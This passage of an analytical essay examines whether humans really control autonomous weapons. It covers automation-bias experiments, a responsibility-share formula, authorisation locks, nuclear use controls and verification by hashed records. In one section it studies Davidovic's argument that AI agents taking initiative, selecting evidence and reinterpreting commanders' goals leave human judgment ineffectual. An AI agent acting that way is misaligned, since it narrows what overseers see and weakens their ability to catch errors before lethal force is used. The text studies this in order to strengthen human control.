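Wood could reasonably say that she controls the weapon in all four cases, and she should answer for all four strikes. But controlling a weapon is different from deciding about a target. Only the strike on one of the original tanks, with its crew still fighting, is clearly a human decision about that target. The ninth tank is the borderline case, and resembles an artillery attack on whoever is in a trench. A person watching the surrendering crew might have stopped the attack. Schwarz and Renic, whom Heller quotes, doubt that programming a weapon beforehand is the same as making an "in-the-moment decision to kill", and this case supports their doubt.

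A human decision made earlier counts as a decision about a particular target if it picked out that target and the facts behind it still hold when the weapon strikes. The length of the delay matters less than what can change during it. For example, a decision about an empty bunker may stay sound for a month, while one about a busy road may be out of date in a minute.

### People, objects and the people inside them

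The moral arguments, if sound, would justify reserving different functions for humans, and some are no longer persuasive when the target is an object with nobody in it.

| Argument | What it would make human-only | Does it cover unoccupied objects? |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Watching and stopping, but only while people do it better | Yes, if a mistake could harm civilians or their property |
| Dignity | Approving the attack on each person, or on each known group | No |
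| Right reasons | Approving attacks that may kill, and weighing civilian harm | Only if people nearby may die |
| Mercy | The final chance to withhold force | No |
| Responsibility | Setting the aim and limits, accepting the error rate and activating the weapon | Yes |

None of these moral arguments requires a human to detect targets, track them or guide the weapon. The argument from responsibility applies most widely, because someone should answer for a wrongly destroyed school even if it was empty, but it allows the machine to select individual targets. The argument from dignity requires a human to approve each attack, as most campaigners want, but it applies only to attacks on people and rests on the most disputed premise.

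Amoroso and Tamburrini would extend the dignity argument to decisions about property, but it is hard to see whose dignity a machine offends by destroying an unmanned radar, even though somebody owns it. Their proposed rules are more selective, treating human combatants and occupied vehicles differently from unoccupied ones. Attacks on tanks, ships and command posts usually kill the people inside, so a rule that protected only people in the open would leave out many of the people the dignity argument is about.

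Asaro leaves missile defence as a borderline case for negotiators to settle. When a Phalanx gun fires at an incoming missile, there is nobody on board whose life a person should have considered, and the remaining concerns are stray rounds and who is responsible for them. If the gun fires at an aircraft with a pilot, every argument in the table applies.

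## Measuring whether the person really performs the function

The law and some of the moral arguments can require a person to confirm a target or approve an attack, but assigning someone a task does not ensure that she performs it. Suppose the operator of a sentry gun sees a picture of each vehicle on the road, labeled by recognition software, and has five seconds to approve or reject an attack. Over a month she approves attacks on all sixty vehicles that the software labels as rocket launchers, and on no others. She formally confirmed every target, but anyone who knew the labels could have predicted all her decisions, and the gun would have fired at the same vehicles if someone had connected it directly to the software.

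An operator's record doesn't show whether she studied each picture and agreed with the machine's label or pressed the button without looking. To find out more, evaluators can measure how closely her decisions follow the machine's output, or give her wrong advice and see whether she rejects it.

### The human share of the outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish an operator's role responsibility, meaning the duties she has on paper, from her causal responsibility, meaning what she actually contributes to the outcome. They measure the contribution by how uncertain the outcome remains for an observer who knows everything the machine produced. If the machine's output settles whether the weapon attacks, the operator contributed nothing. Any remaining uncertainty comes from her. The human share is

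H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where *Z* is the outcome (attack or no attack), *Y* is the machine's output and *H* is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For an outcome with two possibilities, one of which has probability *p*,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when the chances are even and 0 when the outcome is certain. H(Z | Y) is the average entropy that remains once the observer knows *Y*.

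Suppose the software flags half of all detected objects as targets, and the operator departs from its advice at random 1 time in 100. To an observer who cannot see the software's output, an attack is as likely as not, so the entropy H(Z) is 1. If the observer can see the output, they can predict her decision with 99 per cent confidence, and the entropy falls to 0.08. The human share is therefore about 8 per cent. If she departs from the advice 1 time in 5, it is about 72 per cent.

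Random disagreement thus raises the score but contributes nothing useful. In the table below, which extends the example, the software is wrong about 5 per cent of contacts, equally often in each direction. The careful operator rejects 90 per cent of the software's wrong advice and 2 per cent of its correct advice.

| Operator | Human share | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 0% | 5% |
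| Departs at random 1 time in 100 | 8% | 6% |
| Departs at random 1 time in 5 | 72% | 23% |
| Tosses a coin | 100% | 50% |
| Careful operator | 34% | 2.4% |

The careful operator halves the number of mistakes but has a much smaller share than someone who tosses a coin. An operator can even do valuable work with a very low share. If the software is wrong only once in 1,000 contacts and the operator catches every error without adding any of her own, her share is about 1 per cent. She is an excellent fail-safe, but her share is barely higher than that of someone who approves everything.

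A low score is therefore a reason to investigate an operator's role, but a high score is not enough to show that she performs it well. To judge the quality of her work, we also have to compare how often she rejects wrong advice with how often she rejects correct advice. Someone who decides by tossing a coin would reject both at the same rate. The further the first rate exceeds the second, the better she distinguishes good advice from bad.

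Douer and Meyer applied their formula to a simple weapon whose software classifies each contact before an operator decides whether to attack. They assumed that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how good the software is and has some information of her own. Her share falls as the software improves, because she relies on it more. It drops below 20 per cent when the software is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero when the software is more than three times as good.

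The operator's share is larger if she and the designers disagree about how bad particular mistakes are. If she thinks hitting a civilian vehicle is far worse than the designers assumed, she has reason to give the software's advice less weight, even if the software recognises vehicles better than she does.

In this model, the operator has the same share whether the weapon waits for her approval or fires unless she stops it, because she decides on every contact either way. This result holds only because the model ignores time. If she is still looking when the five seconds run out, the weapon that needs approval holds fire and the other shoots.

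### When a larger human share makes things worse

Douer and Meyer's model describes an ideal operator, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) tested it on real people, 60 students playing quality inspectors in a factory. For each item, a student saw a rectangle whose length hinted at whether the item was defective and a red or green signal from a classification system, then accepted or rejected the item. For half of the students, the lengths for defective and sound items overlapped so much that length alone was a poor guide. Every student worked with both a weak system, which was right 69 per cent of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87 per cent.

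| Student and system | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, weak system | 69% | 77% |
| Weak judge, strong system | 12% | 46% |
| Strong judge, weak system | 87% | 85% |
| Strong judge, strong system | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except when weak judges used the strong system. These students overestimated their own ability and overruled the system too often. Even with its help, they distinguished good items from defective ones less well than the system did alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the signal. A second experiment, with 30 students, found almost the same thing, with a share of 43 per cent where the model predicted 12.

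For weapons, a rule requiring a minimum human share could therefore get people killed, because an operator who judges vehicles poorly could meet it by overruling good advice. These students also trusted a good machine too little, which complicates the common view that people are too ready to obey machines.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that audit software, it leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they act on the machine's bad advice, and an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine did not warn them. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

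Trusting automation too much or too little can be deadly. Misplaced reliance on automation contributed to Patriot missile batteries shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

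*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on the subject with a military task. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, each participant did ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds in each to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, participants then received advice that was randomly correct or incorrect, and they could change their answer. The advice was described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst that was either extensively tested and trained or still in training.

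Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching in response to the algorithm was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

Switching wasn't always a mistake, however, because some of the advice was correct. The participants could also barely tell the aircraft apart. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser.

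Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age from the earlier sample who had been to university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the algorithm was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, but this information made almost no difference to the civilians.

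The researchers cautiously attribute the gap to military education and training in AI. But the cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77 per cent right in practice against 52 per cent for the civilians. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The civilians had also taken the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI. Although the cadets were better at resisting bad advice, they were no more willing than the civilians to switch to the right answer when the advice was correct.

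*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a much more alarming result. In the first experiment, 135 people took part in a simulated drone operation. They saw eight images in succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, they answered again, and they decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

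The robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, little better than guessing. In 61.9 per cent of cases, they reversed their decision about whether to kill. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference.

These people had already committed to an answer, and they made the final decision. If they and the robot each chose "enemy" about half the time, the human share under Douer and Meyer's formula would be roughly 75 per cent. Even with such a large share, they did worse because of the robot.

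The participants may not have been foolish to switch. They did not know that the advice was random, never learned whether they had been right, and on average rated the robot as highly intelligent. Suppose a participant is right 72 per cent of the time and believes that the robot is right 80 per cent of the time. If they disagree, and their errors are independent, the participant should put the chance that the robot is right at about 61 per cent, so it is reasonable to switch. The participants were wrong about the robot's accuracy, and they had no way to correct that belief.

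Unlike recognising an aircraft, weighing civilian harm often has no right answer. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of advice on this function in *Robots in the moral loop*. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human assistant. They then faced a dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians to the reverse. The assistant first recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answer, 20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

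Every cadet received advice, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed their minds just because they were asked again. The changes also weren't necessarily errors. But they show that a commander's judgment about civilian lives may depend on which consideration the adviser mentions last. A weapon that presents military advantage in large figures and civilian harm in a footnote could have a similar influence without recommending anything.

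Language models add another difficulty because they explain their advice fluently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that such explanations make advice more credible, and that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it only when checking the machine's answer is easier than working out the answer alone. The review also cites a finding that people who used fluent AI assistance felt they understood a subject well but learned the least.

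Convenience also affects whether people correct a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system and were less likely to correct its mistakes if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A weapon's interface that lets the operator approve with one click but requires a written reason to refuse would create the same incentive to accept the system's suggestions.

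### What volunteers can show about trained crews

Such experiments can show that a person who makes the final decision may still adopt a machine's mistakes, and which changes to the task make this more or less common. A navy cannot use them to work out how many of its radar operators' approvals are worthless.

Some evidence suggests that experiments on volunteers exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. All four without it used experts working on tasks from their own field. Three of the nine also gave experts realistic tasks, and found much weaker bias. Another five recruited people from an online marketplace for small paid jobs, who gain by finishing quickly and have no stake in the answer. Holbrook and colleagues say their simulation was not intended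 to reproduce military procedures for identifying targets.

Real operations may still be harder in ways that a 12-minute survey cannot capture. Crews are tired, frightened and busy, and their superiors may expect them to keep up with the machine. The advice in the aircraft experiments was often wrong, but good software rarely makes mistakes, so an operator might see hundreds of correct labels before a wrong one. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

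The experiments also deal mostly with errors of commission. The West Point study could not measure errors of omission, because participants had no chance to correct an answer unless they received advice. With a weapon, an error of omission might be an operator failing to notice a school bus that the software never displayed.

The best evidence of whether a crew catches the software's errors comes from testing that crew on the real interface at a realistic pace, with wrong recommendations secretly inserted. Ordinary service produces too few errors to learn from. If the software is wrong about 1 vehicle in 200 and an operator reviews 40 a shift, she sees an error about once every five shifts, and nobody may find out whether she caught it. Even a planned test needs many errors. If an operator catches 18 out of 20, the result is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 per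 cent.

### Davidovic's argument about AI agents

A test with inserted errors works only if the operator can see something that would expose the errors. The philosopher Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that newer AI systems increasingly make this impossible. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. She is concerned with AI agents built on language models, which break a goal into steps, carry them out with tools such as sensors and databases, and repeat the process until they reach the goal.

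In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander believes there is a hostage on one of several trucks and asks an agent to find out which. The agent can send a drone for another look without asking anyone, which she calls initiative. It interprets conflicting reports, such as when a radar and a camera measure different speeds and it concludes that they tracked the same truck. It divides the commander's goal into smaller ones and reorders them as the situation changes. It also has a memory, so it may accept a less certain match because shade altered the colour of a similar vehicle last time.

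These abilities make agents useful for data fusion, the combining of reports from many sources into one picture. As a result, by the time the commander sees a marked truck, software has chosen the evidence, set how much weight to give it and determined whether to consult her sooner. Davidovic concludes that human judgment in that part of the process becomes "substantively ineffectual".

Davidovic's reasoning depends on a minimum standard for human judgment, which is that what the person thought, and how they came to think it, must help explain why this target was struck and not another. In her view, the intentions behind the operation and the data about possible targets mainly explain that choice. An AI agent reinterprets the intentions and selects the data, so the human decision that follows explains very little.

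Davidovic considers three objections:

- **People exercised judgment when they built and tested the agent.** She accepts that a person need not decide at every step, but thinks this judgment is too remote. The agent creates its own smaller goals and changes its plans in light of its memory, so neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's adequately explain what happens.
- **People can supervise the agent as it works.** She replies that it processes too much, too quickly, for anyone to follow. People would need another AI tool to supervise it, and that tool would have to interpret events as well. They would then be judging whether the tools worked properly and not whether the truck was a target.
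- **A person still makes the final decision.** She compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer passed on the evidence against him but withheld his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's selection of evidence explains the wrongful charge.

The prosecutor example is persuasive about that one mistake, but it doesn't show that prosecutors' judgment is generally ineffectual. A good prosecutor also drops weak cases, asks the police for more evidence and hears from the defence. Commanders have long depended on evidence that other people selected, as the F-16 pilot in Ekelhof's example depended on a targeting cell. Davidovic can answer that the cell's selection was a human judgment, whereas an agent's is not. This difference matters if the aim is to have people make the decision, but it matters less if the aim is only to catch errors.

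Her standard is also a matter of degree. If an agent proposes ten trucks as targets and the commander rejects four after looking at separate drone footage, her judgment explains why those four survived. If she sees only the agent's summary, her judgment probably explains nothing. The argument is therefore strongest against an operator whose only evidence comes from the agent, and it weakens as she gains other sources.

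Davidovic does identify a step that Douer and Meyer's measure can miss in practice, which is the machine's choice of what to show the operator. Suppose an agent checks 1,000 vehicles and shows an operator 20, of which she rejects half after careful study. If testers count only the 20, her share looks large. They overlook the other 980 and any report the agent discarded, such as a warning that refugees were using the road. The full formula covers everything the machine did, so testers who use it should start with the agent's first selection rather than with what reaches the operator's screen.

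It is unclear how much armed forces already rely on such agents. Davidovic illustrates the task with Anduril's Lattice, which combines information from thousands of sensors, but says there is no public evidence that Lattice is built around a language model. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy does call for agents in work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

She regards a ban on agents for data fusion as unrealistic. Instead, she recommends that governments stop treating human judgment as the main safeguard where it cannot be effective, because relying on it distracts them from better safeguards, such as more demanding tests and fixed rules that no language model interprets. She thinks human control can still reduce the danger from simpler systems, such as object recognition on an attack drone. Her argument is about decisions prepared by agents, so it would apply even if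 a person then fired an ordinary missile.

### Four conditions for a real human function

One can derive the conditions for a real human function from a single wrong recommendation. Suppose software labels a crane as a rocket launcher. To stop the attack, the operator needs time to examine the case before the weapon fires, information that reveals the mistake, the competence to recognise it, and the ability to prevent the attack by refusing. If any of these is missing, she will approve the attack, or reject it only by luck.

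| Condition | How it can fail | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Forty vehicles arrive in a minute, leaving 1.5 seconds for each | Insert errors at the busiest pace the crew will face |
| Independent information | The operator sees only the software's label and a cropped picture | Check whether each inserted error is visible in something the software did not select |
| Competence | The operator cannot tell a crane from a launcher | Have her identify vehicles without the software |
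| Power to refuse | The weapon fires when she does not answer, or superiors punish delay | Record what the weapon and the superiors do after a refusal |

Independent information is the easiest condition for designers to appear to meet without actually meeting it. If fog or a decoy has misled the software, a second picture from the same camera adds little. A separate sensor, a report from people nearby or access to data the software discarded would add more. Douer and Meyer reach a similar conclusion from their model, in which people have a significant share only if they supplement the machine or outperform it at something.

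Competence includes knowing when the machine is likely to be wrong. Holbrook's participants, who trusted bad advice too much, lacked this knowledge, as did the weak judges in the factory experiment, who trusted good advice too little. Operators should therefore learn the software's error rates in conditions like those they will face, and get regular feedback on their own decisions.

The power to refuse has to be practical as well as formal. Refusing should take no more effort than approving, and the weapon should hold fire if the operator does not respond. If it instead attacks after a few seconds of silence, an operator who is too busy to respond loses the power to refuse.

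Others have proposed similar lists. *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control* (Jaura, 2026), an opinion article, adds clear legal responsibility. Responsibility gives an operator a reason to be careful, but it cannot help her notice that the system has mislabelled a crane. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two broader conditions for human control: the system responds to people's reasons, and its behaviour can be traced to someone who understood it and could influence it. A well-designed Harpy might meet both conditions without anyone confirming the particular radar it attacks, so human control in this sense is easier to achieve than having a person perform the function.

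The four conditions give a person the opportunity to judge, but she may not use it. A common remedy is to have people record their own answer before they see the machine's. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* finds that this reduces over-reliance, but it is no guarantee. Holbrook's participants answered first, and more than half the time they still deferred to a robot that answered at random. Only a test with inserted errors can show whether the crew uses the opportunity to judge.

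Some functions will fail the conditions however good the crew is. Nobody can confirm forty targets in a minute or reconstruct an agent's reading of a thousand reports. Calling confirmation a human function in such a case hides the fact that the machine performs it, and exposes the operator to blame for errors she could not have caught. The commander can slow the attack or send fewer targets to each operator. Otherwise, it is more honest to record confirmation as the machine's function and ask whether that is legally and morally permissible. People would then have to use their judgment earlier, when they set the weapon's limits, as Cummings proposed in her case for certification.

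## Building a human-only function into a weapon

An operator's role is optional if the weapon can attack without her, even if she has the time, information, skill and power to refuse. Akkus (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems Under International Law*, concludes that a weapon should be incapable of selecting or attacking a target without human input. Engineers can meet this requirement with an authorisation step, where the weapon stops and waits for a message from a person.

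### The authorisation step

Suppose an armed drone finds what may be a rocket launcher 80 kilometres from its operator. The drone sends pictures to her console by radio, and she decides whether to attack and sends her command back.

The console must first show the operator enough to judge the target. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) would require the commander to have enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". Without it, the commander would have to hold fire. Read literally, this would rule out most digital cameras, which process their raw data before anyone sees a picture. A workable version would forbid reliance on the software's labels but allow ordinary image processing. The operator also needs to know how old the picture is,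 so the US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends a time stamp on the sensor data used to select a target.

The operator's reply must be hard to give by accident. Under the guide, firing takes at least two separate messages, first one to arm the weapon and then one to fire it, each sent by a distinct action. A slip of the hand or an electrical fault might produce one of them, but is unlikely to produce both. Gubrud and Altmann instead suggest one unmistakable action to select the target when there are several candidates, and another to begin the attack. Their version makes it clearer which object the operator meant to strike, but neither version makes the operator think about whether to strike it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation's remark that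 an operator "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" would exercise little judgment, if any.

The weapon also has to confirm who sent the command. Under the guide, the drone accepts commands only from its authorised controller, and each weapon responds only to messages that carry its own identifier. If a command is invalid, the drone refuses it, reports the failure and carries out a preset action. Gubrud and Altmann would add physical keys, which the operator and the commander must each keep under their control. The weapon would not work without these keys.

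These checks identify a console or a key more reliably than a person. They may not show that a person is involved, because the guide allows the authorised controller to be software. It recommends that weapons fire only with human consent, or with the controller's consent under criteria that an operator has set or verified, and it describes human control as "preferred". This is still stricter than the previous edition. NDIA, an American defence industry association, complained in a 2015 briefing that the guidance then in force let autonomous systems take over any function.

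The scope of the command matters as much as who sends it. An operator who permits one missile against one vehicle has approved that target, but if the same button permits attacks on any launcher in a valley, the weapon will choose the targets. In one of the guide's examples, launching the drone can itself count as authorisation to fire. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much narrower release for cases that need a human decision. The system sends the responsible person a fixed description of the proposed act and, if she approves, carries out only that act.

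An approval must also expire. A lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers five kilometres in five minutes, so the scene that justified a five-minute approval may change before the approval runs out. The guide recommends an expiry time that suits the mission. But even a ten-second approval can be too long if a bus pulls alongside after three seconds, so the operator also needs a way to call off the attack. The guide suggests that this may require a separate command path, so that one fault cannot disable both the weapon's normal controls and the means of stopping it.

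The designer must also decide what happens if the link fails. The guide gives the example of a drone that has orders to return to base if it loses contact, and receives a command to fire just before contact is lost. It recommends that the drone and its weapons be in a state the operator expects if contact resumes. American policy bars semi-autonomous weapons from choosing new targets after losing contact, and the draft rules in Geneva would limit who may change a mission. Blycha and colleagues would let a weapon continue within the area, period and class of targets its commander had set, but its authority would lapse beyond those limits. This rule keeps the mission within human limits, but if a person must approve each target, the weapon's authority must lapse as soon as it loses contact.

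### Locks, settings and procedures

How easily a human authorisation step can be removed depends on how the maker builds the weapon. According to *killer robots soldiers that never sleep* (2016), an operator of South Korea's Super aEgis II, an automated gun turret, must enter a password to unlock its firing ability and then give a manual command to shoot. An engineer at the manufacturer, DoDAAM, said that the original version could fire automatically, but that all the customers had asked for safeguards. StrategyPage (2020) reports that the company can change most of the safety features at a customer's request, to allow automatic detection and then firing under software control.

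A human-only function can depend on a lock, a software setting or a written procedure.

| | Lock | Software setting | Written procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prevents an attack without a person | The firing mechanism cannot work without a physical key or a coded message that a person controls | The software waits for approval while the setting is on | The crew obeys an order to wait for approval |
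| Who can undo it | Whoever can rebuild or replace the locked part, usually the maker or the state that owns the weapon | Whoever has authority over the software, perhaps the maker or a military technician | The commander who gave the order, or a crew that disregards it |
| What an outsider could notice | Physical work on the weapon, if inspectors can examine it closely | Usually nothing | Nothing on the weapon itself |

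The US Department of Defense guide strongly favors building safety into the design over relying on procedure. It follows an American military standard under which engineers first try to eliminate a hazard through the design, then add protective devices and warnings, and rely on signs, procedures and training last. The standard is about preventing accidents, but the same ranking makes sense for human control, because a lock built into the weapon stays in place even if a tired crew forgets an order.

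A lock reserves a function for people only if the machine cannot supply the input itself. If the computer that selects targets can also generate the approval message, the lock is effectively a setting. The guide recommends separating safety-critical software from the rest, keeping AI out of the firing circuits, and isolating the weapon from electrical power until someone intends to fire. With a cryptographic lock, the weapon checks a coded message that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so the key has to stay with a person.

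Even a good lock restrains the crew and the field commander more than the state that owns the weapon, because a government that controls the factory can order a version without the lock. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) therefore advises states to write rules about human obligations and responsibilities rather than technological fixes. This advice also suits a field where technology changes quickly. But a rule requiring human approval is easier to break if every weapon has an automatic mode, so the choice of mechanism still matters.

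### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear weapons have the longest record of such controls. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, defines "use control" as the measures that allow authorised use and "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. These measures combine the weapon's design with operating procedures, security and safety rules, so the American military does not rely on locks alone even for nuclear weapons.

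A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Someone must enter the correct code before the warhead arms, which protects the weapon in transit and storage, according to an article in War on the Rocks. American engineers began developing these locks urgently in the early 1960s, after a congressional committee had criticised the control of American weapons based with NATO allies. The original name was "prescribed action link", but officials changed "prescribed" to "permissive" to make it sound less restrictive, hoping to placate the armed forces, who worried that a lock might stop a weapon from working when they needed it.

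The two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in any sensitive task. The rule is partly a procedure, but hardware can support it. In American missile silos, for example, two officers had to turn keys at the same time, and the keyholes were too far apart for one person to reach both. The second officer protects well against a rogue colleague but less well against a shared mistake, because both officers may rely on the same misleading message.

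Another article in War on the Rocks distinguishes two kinds of code. An authentication code proves that the person giving an order is entitled to give it, whereas an enabling code physically unlocks the missile or warhead. Crews of Britain's missile submarines authenticate a launch order and several people must act together to carry it out, but they do not need an enabling code from London. The usual justification is that a submarine must be able to retaliate even if an attack has destroyed the government. For this weapon, Britain has accepted a weaker way of reserving the launch for humans to avoid the risk that a lock would prevent a launch the government wanted.

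These controls keep subordinates from launching without an order, but they do little to improve the order itself. Several nuclear-armed countries give one political leader the legal authority to order a launch. The American system puts speed first once the president has decided, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*. Engineers also did not design permissive action links to exclude machines. A link checks that the code is correct, whether a person or a computer sent it.

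Governments have dealt with that gap mainly through declarations. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France jointly made a similar commitment that year at a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

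The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi is narrower than the 2022 commitments. Suppose a president receives a warning, generated by software from radar data, that missiles will land in twelve minutes, and no person has checked the analysis. This is consistent with the 2024 statement because the president still makes the decision, but it would be hard to reconcile with the 2022 promise to keep humans involved in every action critical to informing that decision.

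In December 2024 Congress put part of the American position into law through the annual defence act, which declares a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out the president's decision requires positive human actions. A year later the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. Several nuclear-armed states, including the United States and Russia, voted against it.

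| Measure | What it reserves for people | What holds it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive action link | Arming the warhead, for whoever controls the code | Hardware |
| Two-person rule | Sensitive tasks, including launch | Procedure, sometimes with hardware |
| American, British and French commitments, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Declaration |
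| American and Chinese statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Declaration |
| American defence act, 2024 | Positive human actions in carrying out the president's decision | Statute, which Congress can change |

Nuclear weapons are a good precedent for locks that bind subordinates, but a much weaker one for locks that bind governments. Their owners also have a strong interest in locking them, because they fear theft and rogue officers more than they value letting a junior crew fire quickly. A force that expects jamming and has thousands of cheap drones may see less benefit in locks.

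### Checking that a person was in control

If a state promises that people will approve every drone attack, other states have no easy way to check. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) explains that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easier to verify, because inspectors can see bomb bays, guns and weapon mounts. But around 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up soon. He therefore proposes a treaty that would allow remotely controlled attacks and ban most autonomous ones. The same drone could carry out either kind, depending only on its software. Armed forces would object to inspectors reading that software, and it could be changed after an inspection.

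*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a related difficulty. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. AI has no equivalent, and researchers cannot yet look inside a neural network and produce evidence that all experts would accept.

In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking attacks afterwards instead of certifying weapons beforehand. The scheme, which Altmann restated in 2024, works like this:

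1. The control station records what the operator saw, her commands, a video of her hands on the controls, and codes that identify her and her commander.
2. A device called a glass box, whose hardware and software are open to examination, computes a hash of the record and stores it with the time of the command. A hash is a short code calculated from data. Changing even one bit of the record would produce a different hash, but nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
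3. A second glass box on the weapon records the time of firing. The control station sends it the hash and the time of the command, which shows that the two were in contact.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the hashes, while the state keeps the records.
5. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the organisation asks for the record of a particular attack. It recomputes the hash, compares it with the stored one, and checks that the command came before the shot.

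The scheme suits military secrecy because inspectors hold only meaningless strings of characters until they ask for a record. Altmann expects it to cost very little compared with the weapons, since armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks.

Random checks could also deter cheating. If 5 per cent of a state's attacks lacked a valid human command, inspectors who examined 50 attacks at random would have about a 92 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. At 1 per cent, the chance would be about 40 per cent. These figures assume that every attack is on the inspectors' list and that inspectors can recognise an invalid record. Either assumption could fail, so inspectors would also need other evidence, such as reactions too fast for a person or a swarm that splits into more groups than its operators could control. Gubrud and Altmann add that a state could hardly hide the large-scale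 testing that effective autonomous weapons would need.

A matching hash proves that the state has not altered the record since the attack, but not that the operator understood what she saw. Gubrud and Altmann also concede that it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person. The video and the record of what the console displayed would at least show investigators how much time she had to decide. The scheme also cannot stop an unlawful attack, because a glass box only records the shot. In 2024 Altmann still listed basic work to be done, including tests of the devices, rules for weapons that destroy themselves when they strike, and a systematic study of cheating.

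Work since then has added possible components but not a finished system. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport", which would use cryptography to track individual warheads while preserving secrecy. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is mainly about data centres, but suggests that tamper-resistant hardware attached to AI chips might also verify how certain drones make decisions. If the hardware only verified compliance, a state could stop the checks and break its commitment at any moment. The arrangement might still be stable if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind to a breach.

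Blycha and colleagues go further by combining record-keeping with technical limits on what the weapon can do. A chip inside the weapon would check each proposed act against the rules of engagement and the mission plan, and would block any act outside them, even when the weapon was out of contact. For chosen classes of attack, the weapon would need permission from two separately run systems, one for a commander and one for a legal officer. The records would include the names of the officers responsible.

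This comes closer than a glass box to reserving a function by design, but the two permissions may not both be human judgments. Each comes from software that applies clauses written in advance and can allow an act without human input. The function would be human-only if the clauses always referred the attack to the officers themselves. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot ensure the quality of a person's evaluation, and they list testing as an open question. Their worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, so it involves no judgment about a target.

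### The costs, and when holding fire is safe

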